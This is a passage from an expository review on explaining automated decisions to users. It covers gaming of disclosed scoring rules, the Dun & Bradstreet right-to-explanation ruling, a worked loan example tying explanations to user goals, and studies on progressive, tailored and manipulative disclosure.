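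Both figures are imprecise because each comes from 200 to 250 weekly results per condition. The rules were also poor to begin with. Phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. A lender with a better model would have more accuracy to lose. People whose access to credit depended on the score might also try harder than people who stood to gain a few dollars, and would have more time to learn from each other.

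The usual alternative to disclosure is to keep the rule secret and retrain it whenever people adapt. In a simulation, Björkegren and colleagues found that this could be slow. Retraining reduced the squared error of a rule that people had learned to exploit from 3,961 to 8.37 after two rounds and 1.96 after 1,000. The new method achieved 1.94 immediately, but it used the exact difficulty of changing each behaviour, which a real lender would have to estimate.

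Disclosing a rule can also lead people to make real improvements rather than cheat. An exam whose marking scheme is public may lead students to learn the material. If a lender discloses that existing debts count against applicants, some may pay off their debts and become safer borrowers. The experiment left out this kind of benefit because making extra calls does not raise anyone's income. Disclosure does less harm when the rule rewards things the developer actually wants people to do.

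### Does a trade secret justify refusing an explanation?

European law does not let companies withhold an explanation just because it would reveal a trade secret. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a woman, CK, whose mobile phone operator had refused her a €10-a-month contract. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating company, had found her not creditworthy enough. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score indicating very good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

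The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the company objected that the logic was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled against the company in 2019, but the city of Vienna then declined to enforce the decision because it thought the company had already disclosed enough. CK went back to court. A court-appointed expert proposed giving her the mathematical formula, the value assigned to each factor in her case, and a list of scores calculated by the same method over a year, so that she could check whether the explanation was true.

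The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people like CK a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The company must give this explanation concisely and in plain language, so that the person can understand the decision well enough to contest it. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation does not meet this standard. In the terms used for Kulesza's experiments, the explanation must be sound and complete enough for the person to challenge the result.

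According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet might tell CK, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years. This would be more useful to her than a formula and reveal less to a competitor. It still carries risks, because researchers have copied models by collecting many such explanations, and other applicants could misstate how long they had lived somewhere.

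If a company believes that an explanation would disclose a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court held that the regulation does not allow this. Under the ruling, an official can compare Dun & Bradstreet's explanation with the actual calculation without showing the formula to CK or a competitor. This check matters in cases like CK's, where the score she received did not match the decision.

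The right to this explanation covers fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, so it applies to an automatically refused loan or phone contract but probably not to an unwanted nursery rhyme.

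## How do a user's goals change what should be shown, and when?

CK went to court to contest a decision, so the judges asked whether an explanation would let her challenge it. If she had only wanted a phone, it might have helped her more to know which contract she could get. What a system should disclose, and when, depends on what its user is trying to do. Five goals cover most cases:

| Goal | What the user must be able to predict or verify | When to show it |
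|---|---|---|
| Get a task done | Which action will bring the result they want | Before they act |
| Correct the system | What a change will do to this case and to others | While they edit, and again afterwards |
| Check one answer | Whether this output is right | Before they accept it |
| Contest a decision | What the system did, and whether the rules allow it | With the decision, without their having to ask |
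| Learn | How new cases will turn out | During practice, but not in the test that follows |

### One rejected loan, five goals

Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at 30 points and adds 0.6 for each $1,000 of annual income. It subtracts 2 for each $1,000 of debt and 6 for each time the applicant has moved in the past three years. Anyone with fewer than 50 points gets no loan. Ana earns $50,000, owes $7,000 and has moved once, so her score is 30 + 30 − 14 − 6 = 40, and the model rejects her.

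If Ana just wants a loan, she needs to know what would get her one. She would qualify if she owed $5,000 less or earned about $16,700 more. Explanations that describe a change that would have produced a different result are called counterfactuals. The lender can't know which change is realistic for Ana. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, propose letting users decide which facts a counterfactual may change. If Ana rules out a higher income, she learns that she should pay off $5,000, and she can ignore the rest of the model. But the advice has to stay true long enough for her to follow it. If the lender retrains the model while she is saving, she may pay off the debt and still not get the loan.

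A user who wants to correct the system needs different information. Ana may find that $5,000 of her recorded debt is a car loan she has already repaid. To discover this, she has to see the facts the lender holds about her. Once the lender fixes the record, her score rises to 50. A loan officer may instead think that the model is too hard on people who move for work, and want to cut the penalty for each move from 6 points to 2. This would raise Ana's score only to 44, so she still wouldn't get a loan, but an applicant with four moves would go from 38 to 54 and get one. Before making the change, the officer needs to see how it would affect other applicants, and some evidence of whether those applicants would repay.

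Another officer may have no power to change the model and only want to check whether rejecting Ana is right. This officer can compare the recorded income and debts with Ana's payslips and credit file, but nothing on the screen can prove whether she would repay. Past cases may help a little. *AIDE* (2024) describes a method that explains a classifier's prediction with training examples chosen to suit the user's purpose. It gives examples that support the label when a message is correctly classified as spam, and adds examples that count against the label when a prediction is wrong. The officer doesn't yet know whether Ana's rejection is right, so the lender would have to show both borrowers like her who repaid and borrowers like her who didn't.

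To contest the decision, Ana has to check what the lender did and convince someone else that it was wrong. The advice to pay off $5,000 is true, but it leaves out the penalty for moving home, which may be her best objection. She needs every factor that counted, the values recorded for her, and some assurance that the lender used this calculation. Faithfulness matters more here than for the other goals. Sokol and Flach suggest that people could use counterfactuals to look for bias, for example by asking whether a different age would have changed the result. A "no" would not rule out bias, because a model that ignores age can still disadvantage young people by penalising frequent moves.

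If Ana wants to learn how the lender judges people, she has to be able to predict new cases herself. She might learn that $1,000 of debt cancels out about $3,300 of income. She could then work out that a friend who earns $60,000, owes $10,000 and hasn't moved would score 46 and be rejected too.

People may use an explanation for a goal it doesn't suit. A chart showing that debt counted most against Ana might lead her to think that paying off $1,000 will be enough, though the chart gives her no reason to believe this. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) compares two remedies for such misreadings. One states what an explanation does not cover, and the other adds a conversational guide to the missing information. People rated a display of influential features as less detailed with the statement alone than without it. They rated the guide as more detailed and more useful than the statement alone.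 These ratings may simply mean that people dislike being told what an explanation lacks without being offered the missing information.

### Testing what people learned

Researchers can test whether people have learned from explanations by taking the explanations away. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), people practised puzzles with actionable explanations, with "placebic" ones that contained no real information, or with none, and then solved more puzzles without help. Scores dropped in the last two groups but not in the group that had received actionable explanations. The analysis excluded attempts that were unfinished, took more than five minutes or contained more than ten mistakes, so it provides little evidence about the people who struggled most.

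*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) compares the same three conditions by people's average error per choice. Between practice and the test, this error fell from 2.95 to 2.52 with actionable explanations, from 3.23 to 2.87 with no explanations, and from 3.36 to 3.05 with placebic ones. Most of the advantage of actionable explanations over none was already present in practice, where the gap was 0.28, compared with 0.35 in the test. Satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .099), so a satisfaction survey would not have identified the explanations associated with the lowest error.

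### Explaining a disappointing grade

What a user wants can change once she sees the output. A student who gets the grade she expected can move on, while one who gets a low grade may want to check or contest it. *How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) tested how the amount of explanation affected students' trust in the grading in both cases. The idea came from a university class in which some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. Students were reassured when the instructor promised a statistical adjustment, but became upset again when they saw their original and adjusted grades.

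The experiment took place in an online course where students graded their own essays and each other's. An algorithm combined the peers' grades and adjusted them for graders who were harsh, lenient or unreliable. Of the 120 students who took part, Kizilcec analysed the 103 who had graded themselves and submitted on time. Each saw one of three messages, chosen at random:

- 39 students saw a single sentence with their grade, "which is the grade you received from your peers". This wasn't quite true, because the algorithm had adjusted the grade.
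- 34 students read that the grade allowed for their peers' bias and accuracy, and that a statistical procedure had estimated both.
- 30 students read the same explanation and also saw each peer's original grade and how the algorithm had adjusted it.

On the same page, students answered four questions about how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged the answers into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted students as disappointed if the grade they had given themselves was more than two points above the one they received.

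| What students saw | Trust, grade about as expected | Trust, grade lower than expected |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 4.18 | 3.02 |
| Explanation of the method | 3.70 | 3.72 |
| Explanation and individual grades | 3.89 | 2.77 |

Overall, the amount of information had no significant effect on trust (p = .42), but its effect depended on whether students were disappointed (p = .035). Disappointed students trusted the system much less than other students when they saw one sentence or all the details, but not when they saw only the explanation of the method. Kizilcec concludes that explaining the procedure restores trust and that too much information reduces it again. The extra grades may have drawn attention back to the low grade. They may also have confused students, who rated their own understanding lower when these grades were shown.

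The evidence that more detail reduced trust is somewhat stronger than the evidence that the explanation restored it. The gap closed partly because average trust was 0.48 points lower among students who got the grade they expected. The reported statistics imply that about half the students in the first and third groups were disappointed. If the same was true of the second group, directly comparing disappointed students gives a p-value of about .08 for the gain from the explanation and .03 for the loss from adding individual grades.

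Lower trust may also have been reasonable. A student who sees grades of 8, 8 and 3 has learned that one classmate disagreed sharply with the others, which she would need to know for an appeal. Showing individual grades is a mistake if the goal is for students to accept their grades, but it may be the most useful thing a course can do to help them contest unfair ones.

### A little first, more on request

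*Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) studies the E-meter, a system that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. People could check its ratings against their own feelings. It gives each of 600 words a positive or negative weight, learned from 6,249 diary-like entries whose writers had rated their own moods. It is not very accurate, with an average error of about 16 points out of 100. One version shows only a gauge for the whole text. The other also colours each word to show how it affects the rating.

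The researchers analysed data from 74 people who used each version to write about an emotional experience. When they had seen only animations, participants expected the version with highlighting to be more accurate. After using both, they no longer rated it significantly more accurate or trustworthy, and exactly half preferred it.

Those who still liked the highlighting said it helped them understand the rating. Thirteen people found it distracting, although a workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. The highlighting also exposed mistakes, such as when the E-meter marked "isolated" as unimportant even though that word held one participant's most negative thought. Both versions used the same model, which based its ratings only on individual words, but about a quarter of those who preferred the gauge thought that version considered the whole context of their writing.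 Some people therefore preferred less information because it let them believe the system was more capable than it was.

In a second study, the researchers interviewed 12 students, half of whom saw the highlighting only if they clicked a button after writing. Several objected to the weight of "I", which the model treated as slightly negative. Research links frequent use of "I" with depression, so the weight was defensible, but it looked like an error. Others expected a text with more green words than red to get a positive rating. But if four green words add 2 points each and "upset" subtracts 12, the total is −4. One student puzzled over the apparent contradiction before working out that some words counted more than others.

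Springer and Whittaker recommend progressive disclosure, an idea from early word processors, which hid advanced commands until people needed them. The E-meter would first show the gauge. One click would bring up a sentence explaining that the rating comes from the weights of words, and a second would show the few most influential words. Further clicks would reveal the remaining words, the training data and a description of the model. Users satisfied with the rating could ignore the explanations, and those surprised by it could keep clicking. One student tried to click the button a second time and was annoyed to find nothing more.

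This would suit someone who wants to keep a mood diary. It would work less well for someone checking a rating, because the opening screen hides the errors they are looking for. It would also be a poor way to tell Ana about her loan. If the penalty for moving home appears only after the third click, she may never find it, because she has no reason to look for a rule she doesn't know exists. A lender could still keep the formula for a later screen, as long as the first screen lists every factor that counted against her.

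The two E-meter studies did not test the full sequence of clicks. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) tested progressive disclosure, which reveals information gradually, with 32 people who read about the data behind an AI system and then criticised the system. It did not effectively reduce mental effort, but people felt they learned more. They preferred detailed explanations to summaries despite the extra effort, and rated the system as fairer and more trustworthy after reading them. People criticising a system may have more use for detail than people writing about their week.

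### Do explanations tailored to the reader help?

A system could also adapt an explanation to the person. In *Learning from How Users Interpret*, Munduku and Negre (2026) did this by reordering six fixed sentences that explained a recommendation. Each of their 122 participants had written about four situations. From this writing, a program estimated which kinds of information, such as price or travel, each person emphasised and which they mentioned together, then ordered the sentences accordingly. If someone cared most about price and often discussed it with travel, the sentence on travel would move up to follow the one on price.

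Participants answered 86.5% of comprehension questions correctly when the order of the six sentences followed their own profile. The figure was 66.0% with another person's profile, 63.9% with an average profile, and 73.0% when a language model chose the order using the participant's profile. These differences are very large for reordering six sentences, so the result needs replication. The order had no reliable effect on whether people accepted the recommendation.

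Researchers have also adapted explanations to readers' expertise. In a test reported in *Mind the Prompt* (2026), language models wrote explanations of task plans for AI experts, subject specialists or non-experts, and people tried to identify the intended reader. They were right 49.8% of the time for a construction project and 62.4% for an agricultural one. In the agricultural case, they recognised 90% of the explanations for AI experts but only 23.3% of those for non-experts. Some of the tailoring was therefore noticeable, but the test did not show that it helped anyone. A non-expert who needs to contest a decision may also need more detail than an expert who is just curious, so designers need to know the reader's goal as well as their expertise.

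### When is a system worth studying?

Even a well-chosen explanation is useless if nobody reads it. Amershi and colleagues draw on Blackwell's research, which treats attention as an investment. People put time into a complicated task if they expect the benefits to outweigh the effort and risks. Office workers, for example, write spreadsheet formulas because they expect to finish a larger job sooner.

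Suppose learning to use a music service's controls takes ten minutes and would save a listener 20 seconds of skipping a day. If the controls certainly work, the listener recovers the ten minutes in 30 days. If the listener thinks they have only a one-in-four chance of working, the expected saving is five seconds a day, and recovering the ten minutes takes 120 days. Many people would reasonably keep skipping, because the calculation depends on what they believe about the controls, whether or not they are right.

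The same reasoning applies differently to the loan officer and the applicant. An officer who handles 20 applications a day and saves a minute on each makes up for an hour of training in three days. Ana may not apply for another loan for years, so learning the whole model is unlikely to be worth her time, but finding the mistake in her record is. This reasoning also fits Kizilcec's results, since students who got the grade they expected had little reason to study an explanation of it.

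A service can change this calculation by making information quicker to read or by showing people what their effort achieves. For example, the MovieLens messages told members how valuable their ratings were. This gave members another reason to rate films, which was to help other people, without explaining how the recommender worked. More ratings help the site and its other members, but rating films takes time and may not improve the rater's own recommendations.

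### Goals that change in response to the system

Seeing what a system can do may also change what people want from it. Amershi and colleagues report that some students building musical instruments with Wekinator adjusted their goals to match what it seemed able to learn. A student who had planned to control notes with small finger movements might find that the system follows the whole arm more reliably, and design the instrument around that instead. Researchers who compared the finished instrument with the original plan would count this as a failure, even though the student may like the new one better. If they measured only satisfaction, they could miss that the student had given up on a better idea. They would need to ask students about their goals both before and after using the system.

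People may adapt to what a system predicts about them, too. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, warn that disclosing algorithmic scores can create self-fulfilling prophecies. If a lender tells Ana only that she is a poor risk, she might give up on paying off her debts and become one. If it also tells her that she is $5,000 away from approval, she has something to aim for.

### When the operator wants something else

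The company that runs a system usually decides what to disclose, and its goals may differ from the user's. A shop wants customers to accept its recommendations, while customers want to avoid buying things they won't like. Kizilcec describes an earlier experiment in which explaining why a system had made its recommendations led people to accept more of them without trusting the system more. If some of those recommendations were bad, the shop gained from overreliance. A shop that judged explanations only by how many recommendations customers accepted would see no benefit in Munduku and Negre's reordered sentences, even if customers understood them far better.

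Satisfaction can be just as misleading. Munduku and Negre cite studies by Tintarev and Masthoff in which personalised explanations made people more satisfied but less effective at making decisions. In another experiment with the E-meter, *What Are You Hiding?* (2018) found that transparency improved opinions of the system's accuracy among people whose expectations the system had most badly violated. The paper also suggests that transparency could make a highly accurate system seem less accurate, and recommends "selective transparency" so that people don't question a system unduly. But nobody can tell which doubts are undue without knowing how accurate the system is. An operator that reveals only what raises few doubts will tend to hide real errors along with apparent ones.

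Klenk (2023) argues in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation* that even a true explanation can be manipulative. On Klenk's "indifference view", manipulators choose whatever influences people effectively, without caring whether it reveals good reasons to them. This differs from the common view that manipulation exploits people's weaknesses. Suppose a lender tests two accurate explanations for rejected applicants. The first covers only their debts, and 2% complain. The second also covers the penalty for moving home, and 5% complain. A lender that simply wants fewer complaints will choose the first, and Ana will not learn about the moving penalty, the rule she had the best reason to contest.
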